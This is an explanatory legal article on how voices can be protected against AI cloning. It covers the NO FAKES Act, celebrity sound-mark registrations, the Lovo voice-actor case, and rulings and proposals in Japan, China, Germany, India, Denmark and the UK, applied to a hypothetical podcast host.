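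The exceptions cover news, documentaries, biography, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, and fleeting uses. FIRE objects that a documentary loses its exception if it creates a false impression that the person took part, and the 2026 text keeps that condition. A convincing re-creation is therefore more likely to lose the exception than a clumsy one. Telling the audience that Reagan's voice is synthetic should help. The bill does not accept a disclaimer as a defence in itself, but a clear one would be good evidence that nobody was misled into thinking he took part.

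The list also has no general exception for speech that the First Amendment protects. Inserra points out that Senator Peter Welch, a co-sponsor, cited an AI-generated attack advert against a Vermont congresswoman as something the bill should stop, because it "was not satire". Political speech can be constitutionally protected without being satire. A court could still refuse to apply the law to such an advert, but someone would first have to pay to litigate the case. The Copyright Office's balancing test would have given judges more discretion but made their decisions harder to predict.

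Cruz's example of The Onion seems easier to settle, because written satire contains no replica and the bill expressly exempts parody and satire. The bill might or might not cover the images that Trump shares, depending on how realistic they are and whether a judge sees them as commentary.

FIRE also worries about developers whose general models sometimes produce a voice that resembles a real person. The wording addresses most of this concern, because it covers only tools that are designed or marketed to copy specifically identified people, or that have little other commercial use. But it also leaves a gap in protection for speakers. Lovo sold a clone of Lehrman's voice under the name "Kyle Snow", and a company in its position would argue that it had never specifically identified anybody. Lehrman could probably still sue over audio that the company itself published.

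The critics have the better argument on anonymity. A speaker who has sent a notice could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader, and the clerk would have to issue it if the paperwork was in order. No judge would first consider whether the material was satire or whether its maker had reason to stay anonymous. The speaker would have to swear that she wanted the name only to protect her rights, but that oath would do little to protect someone who had mocked a powerful person.

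Finally, EFF and its allies say that people will sign the right away. The bill forbids outright transfers during a person's lifetime, but an exclusive ten-year licence could have much the same effect. The letter's example is an ordinary person who clicks through a platform's terms of service. US law often treats a click as a signature, so protection would depend mostly on the requirement for a specific description, and the bill does not say how specific it must be. Union members could also agree to longer terms through collective bargaining, but they would at least have a union negotiating for them.

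### What the podcast host would gain

If the bill became law and the network then published new adverts read by the departed host's clone, she could sue in federal court wherever she lived, without showing that her voice was widely known. She would have three years to sue from discovering the adverts, compared with one year in New York. If a court treated ten adverts as ten works, she could claim at least $250,000.

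She could also send takedown notices, which she can't easily do now because a copyright notice has to come from the copyright owner or its agent, and the network owns her recordings. Under the bill, the voice being hers would be enough. A podcaster like Sanderson Jones, whose show an intruder kept publishing with a cloned voice, could use the subpoena to find out who was uploading the episodes.

Her old contract might deprive her of much of this protection. The bill would not apply to conduct covered by a contract signed before it became law. If the clause that lets the network use her recordings "in any form and for any purpose" includes clones, she would get neither the ten-year limit nor the requirement of a specific description. If it doesn't, the new adverts would be unauthorised and she could sue. The two sides would still be arguing about what that vague clause covers, although California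 or New York contract law might make it unenforceable anyway.

The bill would not stop the network from replaying her old episodes, because she performed in them herself. The network could also train a new clone of her voice on the archive, provided it did not publish the results, so she would still want a contract that forbids the training.

The bill would make her next contract easier to negotiate. A new network could not validly license her clone for life, and it would have to describe how it intended to use the clone. She should still ask for a date by which the network must take down old adverts, because the bill would let them run after the licence ended.

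## Can a person register their voice as a trademark?

A person cannot register their voice itself as a trademark, but they can register a recording of themselves saying a few words as a sound mark, which is a particular sound by which buyers recognize who supplies a product or service. While the NO FAKES Act is pending in Congress, several celebrities have applied to register such recordings, hoping to use the registrations against voice clones, and Matthew McConaughey has already obtained his.

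The podcast host could do the same with the line that opens her show. The registration's value would depend on whether it covers only the recorded sentence or also her voice, which no court has decided.

### What a sound mark covers

Lawyers call a sign a source identifier when it shows where a product comes from and is not the product itself. The trademark lawyer Gerben (2026), in *Julia Louis-Dreyfus Files 4 Trademarks to Fight AI Infringement*, gives the NBC chimes and the "taduum" that opens Netflix programmes as familiar examples. Audiences recognise from these sounds whose programme is about to start, but they don't tune in to hear them.

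A trademark owner can stop other businesses from using the same or a similar sign if buyers would probably think the businesses were connected. The right is tied to particular goods or services. A piano teacher can play the three notes of the NBC chimes to a class without infringing NBC's trademark, because no pupil will think NBC is connected with the lesson.

A voice is harder to treat as a trademark. Listeners may recognise a podcast by its host's voice, but the voice is also much of what they came to hear.

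### From audio file to registration

One of McConaughey's applications shows how the process works. It concerns his line "Alright, alright, alright" from the 1993 film *Dazed and Confused*.

To register a sound, an applicant gives the US Patent and Trademark Office an audio file and a written description. CFJC Today's *Matthew McConaughey Trademarks 'Alright, Alright, Alright!' To Protect Against 'AI Misuse'* (2026) quotes the description of McConaughey's mark as "a man saying" the three words, with the first syllable of the first two words lower in pitch than the second. The description covers the words and their pitch but not timbre, which voice clones reproduce best, and it doesn't name McConaughey. He could point to the audio file, but a defendant could argue that he had registered only a way of saying three words.

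The applicant also lists the goods or services that the sound will identify, which the office groups into numbered classes. If the sound identifies a living person by name, that person must consent in writing. The host's network couldn't register an opening line containing the host's name without her written consent. Taylor Swift gave her express consent to her company's applications, according to Quarles' *Taylor Swift's Trademark Filings for Her Voice and Image*.

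An examiner then decides whether the sound is distinctive. An unusual sound can qualify at once, but a commonplace sound, or one that the product makes in normal use, needs acquired distinctiveness, meaning that the public has learned to associate it with one supplier. In 2009 the office's appeal board refused to register the pulsing noise of a personal alarm, partly because the alarm makes that noise in normal use. An examiner could apply similar reasoning to speech in a spoken recording and ask for evidence that listeners associate the phrase with one supplier.

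If the examiner approves the mark, the office publishes it so that others can object. A person can apply before using the sound in business, as McConaughey's company did, but has to prove use before the office will register the mark.

The company struggled with that last step. According to Trademarkdir's *Serial #98325529*, a copy of the office's records, the company applied in December 2023 to register the line for entertainment services, and the office had approved the application for publication by October 2024. The company sent its proof of use in January 2025. The office objected in June and issued a final refusal on 26 September. The company asked the office to reconsider, and it accepted the proof on 30 September and registered the mark three weeks later.

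The company said it first used the sound for those services on 3 January 2025, more than 31 years after the film came out. Audiences had known the line all that time, but a line spoken in a film is part of the performance they paid to see, and fame alone does not make it a trademark.

### Who has filed

McConaughey's eight registrations cover only four clips, because his company registered each clip once for downloadable recordings and once for entertainment services. Two of the clips are sound marks and two are motion marks, which protect a sequence of movements, such as the roaring lion at the start of an MGM film. *Alright, Alright, Alright*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, matches the registration numbers to the clips. The dates below come from Gleanmark's *J.K. Livin Brands, Inc*, another copy of the trademark office's records.

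| Clip | Registered for recordings | Registered for entertainment services |
|---|---|---|
| Sound: "Alright, alright, alright" | 16 December 2025 (No. 8,070,191) | 21 October 2025 (No. 7,995,951) |
| Sound: "Just keep livin', right? I mean, what else are we gonna do?" | 21 October 2025 (No. 7,995,858) | 21 October 2025 (No. 7,995,852) |
| Motion: seven seconds on a porch | 2 September 2025 (No. 7,931,810) | 21 October 2025 (No. 7,995,851) |
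| Motion: three seconds in front of a Christmas tree | 12 August 2025 (No. 7,893,248) | 21 October 2025 (No. 7,995,959) |

McConaughey's trademarks cover recordings about self-help and spirituality, as well as recorded comedies, dramas and television series. They also cover acting, personal appearances, and film and television production. They don't mention speech software or voice licensing, so he would have to persuade a court that an AI company's customers would think he was connected with the company.

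Swift's company filed three trademark applications on 24 April 2026. Two are for recordings of her saying "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" and "Hey, it's Taylor", and one is for a photograph of her with a pink guitar, as Sherman reported in *Taylor Swift Files 3 New Trademark Applications, Likely to Curb AI Threats*. The applications cover entertainment services, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Gleanmark's *TAS RIGHTS MANAGEMENT, LLC* listed all three as pending in May, and in late November Gerben still described them only as filings.

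News of Lionel Richie's filings came out in mid-June, two months after Swift's (Varvaris, *Lionel Richie Files To Trademark His Voice & Choruses Of Hit Singles*, 2026). His four applications cover recordings of him saying famous lyrics, including "Hello, is it me you're looking for?", "Say You, Say Me" and "Easy Like Sunday Morning", according to Black America Web's *Lionel Richie Is Trying To Protect His Voice In The AI Era* (2026). The Backstreet Boys followed on 24 June with "Hi, we're the Backstreet Boys". ArtistDirect's *Backstreet Boys File Sensory Trademark to Guard Against AI Voice Clones* (2026) says that Swift and Richie had already "registered" their marks, but they had only applied. McConaughey's applications took between 20 and 24 months, so decisions on the 2026 applications may be a long way off.

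On 20 November Julia Louis-Dreyfus filed four trademark applications, covering her image, a scene from *Seinfeld*, a scene from *Veep* and a recording that begins "This is Julia Louis-Dreyfus and my podcast is Wiser Than Me". Gerben expects the applications for the scenes to face serious legal problems, because trademark law does not give actors ownership of their memorable performances.

Her podcast line is much closer to an ordinary trademark, since it identifies the show and its presenter to listeners. Swift's greetings are also promising. They come from promotional clips for her album *The Life of a Showgirl*, according to Particle.news' *Taylor Swift Files Trademarks for Her Voice and Image*. Richie's lyrics look weaker, because people who hear "Say you, say me" will probably think of the song rather than a supplier.

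### Why Lehrman and Sage lost their trademark claims

A speaker can also sue without a registered trademark. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, protects unregistered marks, and courts have long let celebrities use it to claim false endorsement, meaning that someone used their identity to suggest approval they never gave. Tom Waits's federal claim against Frito-Lay was for false endorsement.

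Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued under the same section over the voice clones that Lovo sold. Judge Oetken dismissed the claims but agreed with the actors on two points that may help other speakers.

Lovo argued that the Lanham Act could not protect a voice alone. Judge Oetken saw no basis for excluding voices as a class when courts already protected a celebrity's image or persona. The Act covers any "name, symbol, or device". In a 2008 case about recordings of the sports broadcaster John Facenda, a federal appeals court read those words to include a voice.

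Lovo also objected that the actors were not celebrities. Oetken replied that the Act requires a likelihood of confusion, which does not depend on celebrity. Consumers would not think a completely unknown person was endorsing a product, but Lehrman and Sage had described themselves as sought-after actors known for their voices, which was enough to meet this objection at the motion-to-dismiss stage.

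The claim failed because the actors' voices were not working as trademarks. Oetken conceded that the celebrity cases fit awkwardly with the usual distinction between a product and its label, since celebrities make money from their own identities, but he would not extend those cases to voice-over work. Clients hire Lehrman for his tone, timbre and delivery when reading a script, so his voice is the service itself. One of the actors' own witnesses helped Lovo by describing the voice as a product, complaining that cloning "waters down the actor's product".

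Oetken then compared the voices to the design of a product. A cocktail shaker shaped like a penguin may be memorable, but shoppers generally see the shape as part of its appeal rather than a sign of who made it. So the maker has to prove acquired distinctiveness, with evidence such as advertising spending, consumer studies and press coverage. Lehrman and Sage had not alleged any such evidence.

Greater fame would not have solved the problem. In *Pirone v. MacMillan* (1990), the daughters of the baseball player Babe Ruth sued a publisher that had put three photographs of him in a calendar. They had registered his name as a trademark for paper goods, including playing cards and writing paper. They lost, although nobody doubted that people would recognise him. Buyers could see from the photographs what was in the calendar, but not who had published it. Registering Ruth's name also did not give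 his daughters rights in every picture of him. In Oetken's view, a cloned voice that reads a customer's script is content in the same way as the photographs.

He contrasted this with one image of Elvis Presley. In 1981 a court refused to treat Presley's likeness in general as a trademark. It accepted that a picture of him in a jumpsuit, singing into a microphone, probably could be one, because the public had learned from advertising to associate that pose with his entertainment services.

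Oetken was also concerned about people with naturally similar voices. The Lanham Act does not require knowledge or intent, so if Sage's voice were itself a trademark, she might be able to sue a newcomer to the business who happened to sound like her but had never heard of her. The rule in *Midler* avoids that result by requiring deliberate imitation. Courts have allowed some Lanham Act claims over lookalikes, including one by Woody Allen in 1985, but the advertiser in that case was trading on Allen's identity, while the newcomer would only be doing her own job. Oetken also noted that people can sell trademark rights in their identities, with unsettling results.

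A separate false advertising claim failed because Lovo had openly marketed the voices as clones. Lovo's promise of full commercial rights may have been untrue, but that promise concerned licensing, not the qualities of the product.

Oetken's reasoning applies well to narrators, whose audiences seldom know who is speaking. It applies less well to a podcast host who says her name every week and whose audience follows her from one show to another. Her voice is still part of the show's content, but she has a better chance than Lehrman of showing that it also identifies the show as hers.

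### Three uses of the host's clone

Suppose the host has registered a recording of her opening line as a trademark for podcasts. Like Louis-Dreyfus's, the line gives her name and the title of her show. Suppose also that she controls the show. If the network controlled it, the network would probably own the mark.

A mattress company then makes an advert in which a clone of her voice repeats the line and recommends a mattress. This is the easiest case for her. The words and the voice both match the registration. Mattresses and podcasts are very different products, but podcast hosts often read mattress adverts, so listeners would assume the company had paid her. A label saying the voice is synthetic would help the company only a little, because people know that celebrities now license their clones.

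She would probably win that case without the registration, because the company has used her name and voice to suggest her approval, which is false endorsement. The right of publicity also gives her a state claim. Registration saves her some work, because a court will presume that the mark is valid and that she owns it.

Would her registration cover a rival podcast that uses a clone of her voice as its presenter, under an invented name and without her opening line? Gerben asks almost the same question about whether Louis-Dreyfus's registration would cover a different sentence in her voice, and says courts have not answered it.

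*Pirone* suggests that it would not. Owning the name "Babe Ruth" did not bring rights in every photograph of him, so a registered recording of one sentence is unlikely to bring rights in every sentence its speaker could say. The host could reply that courts compare marks by their overall impression, and that a sound-alike greeting with a few words changed might well be confusingly similar. That argument would help her if the rival opened with "Hello, it's me again, and this is my new show", but not much if the rival published an hour of talk about history or football in her voice.

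She could try a false endorsement claim instead, arguing that listeners think she presents the rival show or has approved it. Her fame as a host makes this more plausible than it was for the voice actors. But the rival would quote Oetken and say that its listeners came to hear the voice. The right of publicity suits her complaint better because she would not have to prove that her voice works as a trademark.

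The third use is a comedy sketch in which a clone of the host delivers her opening line perfectly and then interviews a houseplant. Trademark law is fairly permissive toward jokes like this because a listener who gets the joke is not confused. In the federal courts that cover New York and California, an expressive work may generally use a mark if the mark has some artistic relevance to the work and its use does not explicitly mislead people about who made the work.

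The Supreme Court narrowed that protection in 2023, in a dispute over a dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle. A parodist who uses someone's mark as the brand for their own product is subject to the ordinary confusion test, although the joke still counts in their favour. One sketch within a comedy show would therefore be fairly safe. The risk would be greater for a comedian who opened every episode with the cloned line, or whose sketch was so realistic that people took it for an outtake.

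### What a registration is worth

McConaughey says he wants "a clear perimeter around ownership", with consent and attribution as the norm. Supporters mostly claim that the filings will help a speaker sue in federal court, persuade platforms to remove clones and discourage people from making them.

Lehrman and Sage brought their Lanham Act claims in federal court without registering anything, so the federal court standing that CFJC Today describes as an advantage of McConaughey's strategy matters less than it sounds. A registration does give its owner nationwide rights, and it becomes harder to challenge after five years of use. It also lets the owner seek statutory damages against counterfeits, from $1,000 to $200,000 for each mark and type of product, or up to $2 million if the copying was wilful. A fake episode that began with the host's cloned opening line could well count as a counterfeit,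 but the same fake without that line probably would not.

Bird & Bird go further and argue that McConaughey's registrations reach AI-generated content "regardless of commercial intent". That seems too optimistic. The Lanham Act covers the use of a registered mark in connection with selling, distributing or advertising goods or services. Courts read this broadly, but someone who posts a fake clip just to embarrass McConaughey may not be offering the public any goods or services. Bird & Bird also wonder how closely generated speech would have to match his clips, and whether he has made the required use of the marks.

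The most practical benefit of registration may be help with takedowns. US law has no notice system for trademarks like the DMCA's for copyright, but many platforms have their own complaint procedures, and their staff can check a registration number. A platform may also find it hard to ignore a specific complaint, because a service that keeps supplying someone it knows is infringing can become liable itself. Gerben says celebrities hope platforms will also install controls on similar sounds.

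He is more cautious about what platforms will do, warning in a quote published by ArtistDirect that they may act only on recordings "confusingly similar to the specific phrase that was registered". A reviewer can easily confirm that a clip contains the words "Hi, we're the Backstreet Boys", but deciding whether another sentence sounds enough like the group is much harder, and a platform has little reason to try.

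Nobody has measured whether registering a voice as a trademark deters cloning. McConaughey had not suffered any documented AI misuse when he obtained his registrations, so a lack of clones since then would prove little. A voice-cloning company that wants to avoid trouble could search the register for names and block requests for those people's voices, but an anonymous scammer will not check it.

Other lawyers told Schliep (2026), for *McConaughey Not 'Alright Alright Alright' With AI Fakes*, that they admired the tactic but thought its effect might be limited. Bloomberg Government's *Taylor Swift's 'Bad Blood' With AI Proves Sound Trademarks' Rise* (2026) points out that Congress did not design the Lanham Act for voice cloning, and says that both registration and enforcement are likely to be difficult.

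The cost is modest for a working podcaster. The trademark office has charged a basic fee of $350 per class since January 2025, not including any lawyer's fees. Paying it is reasonable if she introduces her show with the same line every week and doesn't expect the registration to protect the rest of what she says.

She should choose a line she can keep using if she changes jobs. Trademark rights depend on continued use, and courts normally presume that an owner has abandoned a mark after three years without use. If the line names a show and she leaves it, her registration could become worthless. She could still use a line like "Hey, it's Taylor" at a new network.

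### Sound marks in the EU and the UK

The European Union and the United Kingdom also register sounds from audio files, without first requiring proof of use. A registration can be cancelled if its owner doesn't use it for five years. McConaughey's company could therefore have avoided the stage at which the US office refused it, though it would still have needed to show that the sound was distinctive.

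Registering a voice as a trademark can be difficult. In 2021 the EU's General Court rejected an application for the sound of a drinks can opening, then a pause and fizzing, because buyers would hear it as a normal feature of the product. The law firm Bird & Bird describes sound and movement marks as still relatively rare in the EU and UK, though the footballer Cole Palmer obtained registrations in both in 2025 for his "shiver" goal celebration.

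Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, has applied to the EU's trademark office to register a four-second recording of herself saying "Io sono Giorgia Meloni" ("I am Giorgia Meloni"), as Zampano (2026) reported in *Italy's Meloni follows pop stars in seeking to trademark her voice* on 5 October. The words echo a well-known speech of hers from 2019 and the title of her autobiography.

Registration would help her against someone who used the recording, or something close to it, to sell books or courses. It may be much less useful against political deepfakes, because EU trademark owners can generally object only to uses in the course of trade, and a fake speech shared for free on social media may not be used to sell anything.

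## How do other countries protect a voice?

Trademarks are a minor form of protection for a voice outside the United States too. Courts in Japan, China, Germany and India treat a voice mainly as part of someone's personality, like their face. Denmark has proposed a right against realistic imitations under copyright law. The United Kingdom has no general right of this kind. Anyone who publishes online may need to know several of these systems, because a clone made in one country can reach listeners in the others.

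### Kenjiro Tsuda's suit against TikTok

Kenjiro Tsuda is a Japanese voice actor with a distinctive baritone, known for playing Kento Nanami in the anime *Jujutsu Kaisen*. In November 2025 he sued TikTok's operator in the Tokyo District Court. An anonymous account had posted at least 188 videos narrated in a voice like his, according to Jiji Press' *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use*.

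The videos were about urban legends and the occult, and the account that posted them had more than 200,000 followers and a picture resembling a character Tsuda had played. His lawyers estimated that the account earned more than 500,000 yen (about $3,000) a month, according to The Straits Times' *Japanese anime actor fights TikTok over AI voice cloning* (2026). He sued only after TikTok refused to remove the videos, according to the Japanese news site J-CAST ニュース's *津田健次郎さんの「声の権利」認める判決 ものまね芸人はどうなる？* (2026). He asked the court to order their removal based on his right of publicity and the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which forbids businesses to trade on signs that the public associates with someone else.

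TikTok answered that the narrator had a "generic male voice". It also pointed out that the uploader had described the voice on another website as AI trained on a friend's voice (Amber V, 2026, *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*). Google's defence against David Greene is similar, but Google says it hired a professional actor, while TikTok had only an anonymous user's word. The uploader's account had disappeared by May 2026, and TikTok said its servers no longer held the videos.

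On 30 September 2026, the court recognised for the first time in Japan that the right of publicity can protect a voice. It dismissed Tsuda's claim because the account was gone and there was nothing left to remove.

Press accounts conflict on whether the court also found that the videos had infringed his right. Yamaguchi's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, written for the Associated Press, reports that the presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, considered the unauthorised use of Tsuda's voice "an infringement of publicity rights". J-CAST's article states in one sentence that unauthorised use infringes the right and in another that it can. News On Japan's *Tokyo Court Recognizes Voice Rights in Landmark AI Ruling* states only that such use "could violate" the right. The Tokyo Ticker, citing Music Business Worldwide, reports that the court did not decide whether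 anyone had infringed Tsuda's rights.

The last account is almost certainly correct. The words that the Associated Press quotes from the judgment closely follow a general test that Japan's Supreme Court set out in 2012, and they don't mention Tsuda, whose name appears only in the reporter's paraphrase. Because Tsuda asked only for removal, the judge could dismiss the case without deciding whose voice was in the videos.

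Tsuda therefore won a useful statement of the law but no order against TikTok. Other Japanese courts don't have to follow a district court, especially on a point it didn't need to decide, but they have good reason to follow this one.

### What counts as infringement in Japan

Japan's right of publicity comes from court decisions. In the leading case, the pop duo Pink Lady sued over a magazine's use of their photographs in an article about dieting, and lost. According to the summary in *2009 (Ju) 2056, Minshu Vol.66, No.2* (2012), published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, a use is illegal if its sole purpose is to exploit the "customer appeal" of someone's name or portrait.

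Japan's Supreme Court gave three examples: selling the likeness as a product in its own right, putting it on goods to make them stand out, and using it in advertising. In August 2026 the Justice Ministry (法務省) published an expert panel's guidance on applying this test to voices, *肖像、声等の無断利用による民事責任の在り方に関する検討会取りまとめ報告書* (2026). An audiobook, an AI cover song or a talking alarm clock could fall under the first or second example, and a cloned voice-over in an advert could fall under the third.

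The speaker must have customer appeal, but a following in one field or region is enough. If someone has made money from her voice, that is evidence of its appeal. TikTok's argument about "national fame" would therefore matter little in a publicity claim. It is more relevant to the unfair competition claim, because that law protects only signs that are already well known.

Listeners must also be able to tell whose voice it is. The panel accepted that a voice identifies a person less readily than a name or face, so it would have courts consider the context as well as the sound. A title such as "AI singer X performs a song by A" helps prove that the clone uses X's voice. By that reasoning, the Tsuda account's profile picture and viewers' comments on the likeness would have been useful evidence.

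Impersonators usually do not infringe. The panel reasoned that they perform as themselves and attract audiences with their own skill, so they are not simply exploiting someone else's appeal. They may still infringe if customers mistake the imitation for the real person. This is close to the American rule in *Midler*, but the panel did not require the imitation to be deliberate.

A speaker who wins can claim damages, which Japanese courts often set at the fee she would have charged for a licence. She can also ask both the uploader and the platform to remove the content. Tsuda's case shows why a removal claim alone is weak, since the uploader can defeat it by deleting everything and still keep the income. A claim for damages against the uploader would survive the deletion, but the speaker would first have to find out who the uploader was.

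The guidance recognises a separate right not to have one's voice used without good reason. This right protects feelings and reputation, so ordinary people have it too. A court would weigh the speaker's position and the purpose and manner of the use to decide whether the harm goes beyond what people must tolerate in social life. The panel's clearest example is a clone that reads obscene text. The panel thought the uploader would probably be liable even if nobody made money, and that it would make little difference whether the speaker was an actor or an unknown.

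In January 2026, the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2026) thought Japan's existing portrait right was unlikely to cover voices, because that right concerns a person's appearance.

The panel also thought that a company would infringe the right of publicity if it charged for a voice-cloning service and advertised how easily it reproduces a particular star's voice. Someone who sells recordings for training a clone of one named actor might also infringe it. The members disagreed on whether training a model to imitate a particular person is itself an infringement, but they thought a court could stop the training if that was necessary to prevent a later infringement. They also disagreed on whether a performer can transfer the right of publicity to an agency and whether heirs inherit it.

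The ministry wants lawyers, rights holders and businesses to use the report as a guideline, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice*. The report does not bind the courts.

Performers' agencies have a better chance under unfair competition law, because any business can bring a claim if the public recognises its products by the voice. If the voice is well known, the claimant must show that customers are likely to be confused, and a clear disclaimer may defeat the claim. If the voice is famous, the claimant doesn't have to show confusion, and a disclaimer is no defence. In both cases the voice has to indicate where a product comes from. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage's trademark claims in New York failed on the same requirement, and the panel thought that a celebrity's voice in an advert usually would not meet it.

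The Tokyo Ticker, citing the broadcaster NHK, reported in November 2026 that Japan's economy ministry was considering whether to name "voice" in the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. That would settle whether the Act can cover a voice. But unless the amendment also changed the other requirements, a narrator would still have to prove that the public knew her voice as a sign of who supplied the product.

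### China: the audiobook narrator

Since 2021, Article 1023 of China's Civil Code has extended the rules protecting a person's portrait to cover their voice. The Beijing Internet Court applied it to a synthetic voice on 23 April 2024, in a suit by a voice artist identified in the published account only by her surname, Yin.

Yin had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright. The media company gave them to a software company, with permission to use, copy and modify them for its products. The software company made a text-to-speech voice from them and sold it through a cloud platform. The voice eventually reached an app whose customers used it to narrate their own videos, and Yin traced it back from those videos.

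The media and software companies argued, in effect, that the licence covered all this. The court held that copyright in the recordings did not include the right to let others make an AI version of her voice, and that the companies needed her own consent for that.

The test was whether the general public, or people in the relevant field, could connect the synthetic voice with Yin from its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. Including people in the field makes the test much easier for a working narrator to meet, because producers and regular listeners can often name an audiobook narrator, while few members of the public can.

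The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), less than half of what Yin had asked for. The software company and the app's operator also had to apologise. The operator owed no money because it had bought the voice through ordinary channels and was not at fault. The same was true of the cloud platform and a reseller.

The Beijing court's ruling is the most useful foreign ruling for the podcast host who left her network. Under its reasoning, owning her episodes would not give the network the right to clone her voice, and she would not have to show that she was a celebrity.

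China's Civil Code also requires courts to interpret unclear terms in a portrait licence in the subject's favour, and lets either side end a licence with no fixed term after reasonable notice. If courts apply those rules to voices, a clause allowing use "in any form and for any purpose" would be a weak basis for cloning a voice.

### Germany: the voice of Bruce Willis

German courts derive a general right of personality from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality. The right protects everyone, and judges have long accepted that it covers the voice. In 1989 a Hamburg court ruled for the family of the late comedian Heinz Erhardt after a radio advert imitated his way of speaking.

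Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis into German, relied on this right against a YouTuber. The YouTuber had used a synthetic voice like Lehmann's in two videos that mocked politicians and also promoted his online shop. On 20 August 2025 the regional court Landgericht Berlin II ordered the YouTuber to pay €2,000 for each video, €4,000 in total, as the licence fee Lehmann could have charged.

The YouTuber said he had obtained the voice lawfully from a supplier of AI voices, but the supplier could not give a permission that Lehmann had never granted. It also did not matter that software had produced the imitation. The court asked whether a substantial part of the audience would connect the voice with Lehmann, and viewers' comments showed that some had recognised it at once.

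His satire defence failed too. He was free to mock politicians, but he didn't need Lehmann's voice to do it, and the voice was not a target of the joke. The court thought he had used it to draw viewers to his videos and his shop. Viewers might also have thought Lehmann had agreed to take part in the videos.

The Berlin and Beijing courts treated innocent buyers differently. In Beijing, the app's operator owed no damages because it was not at fault. The German payment was based on unjust enrichment, a rule that makes people pay for a benefit they had no right to, even if they were not at fault. A German podcaster who buys a "Kyle Snow" voice in good faith could therefore owe the real actor a fee.

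The Berlin method works well for an actor with an established price. An unknown speaker could ask a court to stop the clone but might recover only a small fee, because few people would have paid her more. German courts award separate compensation for injured feelings only in serious cases. Even Lehmann's €4,000 would hardly deter a successful channel.

### India: quick orders for singers

The Bombay High Court has acted faster and on a larger scale than the others. On 26 July 2024 it granted the playback singer Arijit Singh an interim order against websites that offered AI versions of his voice and against sellers who used his name and image. Like Tom Waits, Singh had avoided endorsing products for years. In September 2025 the court granted similar protection to the singer Asha Bhosle against defendants including the American AI company Mayk.

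India has no publicity statute, so its judges have built personality rights from privacy, passing off and performers' rights. The claimant must be a celebrity, the public must be able to identify her from the use, and the defendant must be exploiting her identity commercially without permission. One court has held in two cases that supplying a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's voice violates the celebrity's rights. That rule applies to toolmakers more directly than most American law does, though Tennessee's ELVIS Act comes close.

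In these orders, the court told the defendants to stop and required platforms to take material down. It awarded no damages because there had not yet been a trial. In Singh's case, it acted without first hearing the defendants. A fast order helps a singer whose clone is spreading, but an order that nobody has yet opposed is weaker authority than a judgment like the one in Berlin.

The orders in the two singers' cases offer little help to an unknown Indian narrator. She could argue that the constitutional right to privacy, which India's Supreme Court recognised in 2017, gives everyone some control over their voice. Those cases did not test that argument, because both claimants were stars.

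### Denmark's proposal to use copyright law

The Danish government's 2025 draft would amend the Copyright Act to bar anyone from publishing a realistic digital imitation of another person's voice, appearance or other personal characteristics without consent, whether or not the person imitated is famous. A separate provision would protect performers against realistic imitations of their performances. Both rights would last until 50 years after death.

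A voice is not a creative work, but Danish officials chose copyright law because it already has rules for removing material from platforms, and they wanted people to be able to use those rules against deepfakes. The protection covers imitations realistic enough to be mistaken for the person. Parody, satire and social criticism are generally exempt.

Under the Danish draft, a speaker could demand removal and claim compensation by the country's ordinary rules. Unlike the NO FAKES Act, the draft sets no minimum sum, so a little-known podcaster would have to prove her loss. The draft concerns publication, so someone could apparently train a clone and keep it private.

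The government planned for the amendment to take effect on 31 March 2026, but parliament may not have adopted it or may have changed the text. A speaker should check the current Copyright Act before quoting the draft to a platform.

### The United Kingdom

British courts have repeatedly declined to create a right in a person's image or voice. Celebrities usually rely on passing off, which requires a reputation that attracts customers, a false suggestion of a connection with the claimant, and resulting damage. Rihanna won on this basis in 2015 over a Topshop T-shirt with her photograph, but only because buyers were likely to think she had approved the shirt. The Court of Appeal confirmed that English law gave her no general control over her image.

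The closest case about a voice dates from 1959, when the actor Alastair Sim tried to stop Heinz from advertising baked beans with an imitation of his voice by another actor, Ron Moody. The courts refused to grant an injunction before trial and left open whether passing off could protect a voice. The first judge, however, thought it would be a grave defect in the law if a company could use another person's voice for gain without consent.

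Courts generally base damages for a false endorsement on the fee the celebrity would have charged. In 2003 the racing driver Eddie Irvine received £25,000 from the radio station Talksport, which had altered a photograph to make him appear to be listening to it. An unknown narrator has no endorsement fee and usually no public reputation, so she would struggle to bring the claim at all. UK law also gives performers some control over copies of their recorded performances, but they commonly sign those rights away, and the rights don't cover an imitation that copies no recording.

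In a consultation on copyright and AI that opened in December 2024, the UK government asked whether people needed more control over digital replicas and whether a personality right would be a suitable way to provide it. The government did not include a draft of such a right, and it described introducing one as a significant step because it would affect far more than AI.

### What a creator with listeners in several countries can rely on

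No treaty gives a speaker the same right to her voice everywhere, so a podcaster with listeners in all six countries has a different legal position in each. The differences are greatest for someone without a large public following.

| Country | Can a little-known speaker object to a clone? | What she could realistically get |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, for serious personal harm; for commercial use, only if her voice attracts customers | Removal and damages for distress, or a licence fee |
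| China | Yes, if people in her field would recognise the voice | An order to stop, an apology and compensation |
| Germany | Yes, if listeners would recognise the voice | An order to stop and perhaps a small licence fee |
| India | Untested | Uncertain |
| Denmark | Yes, under the 2025 draft | Removal, and compensation for proven loss |
| United Kingdom | Rarely | Mostly whatever her contract or data protection law provides |

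A creator can choose between these legal systems only to a limited extent. Within the European Union, if someone infringes her personality rights online, she can sue for her whole loss either where the publisher is based or where her own life and work are centred. She can also sue in any other member state where the material is accessible, but only for the harm done there. These rules help a podcaster in Munich sue a publisher in Lisbon, but they help much less against a company in California, because she would probably need an American court to enforce a German judgment.

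A creator whose voice someone else has cloned will often find it easier to pursue the platform than the person who made the clone, because the platform has a complaints procedure and usually an office in her country. Her complaint should name the law of a country where the platform operates and people can hear the clone. In the European Union, she can also rely on data protection law, including the right to ask for her data to be erased. The AI Act's labelling duties apply whether or not she consented to the clone.

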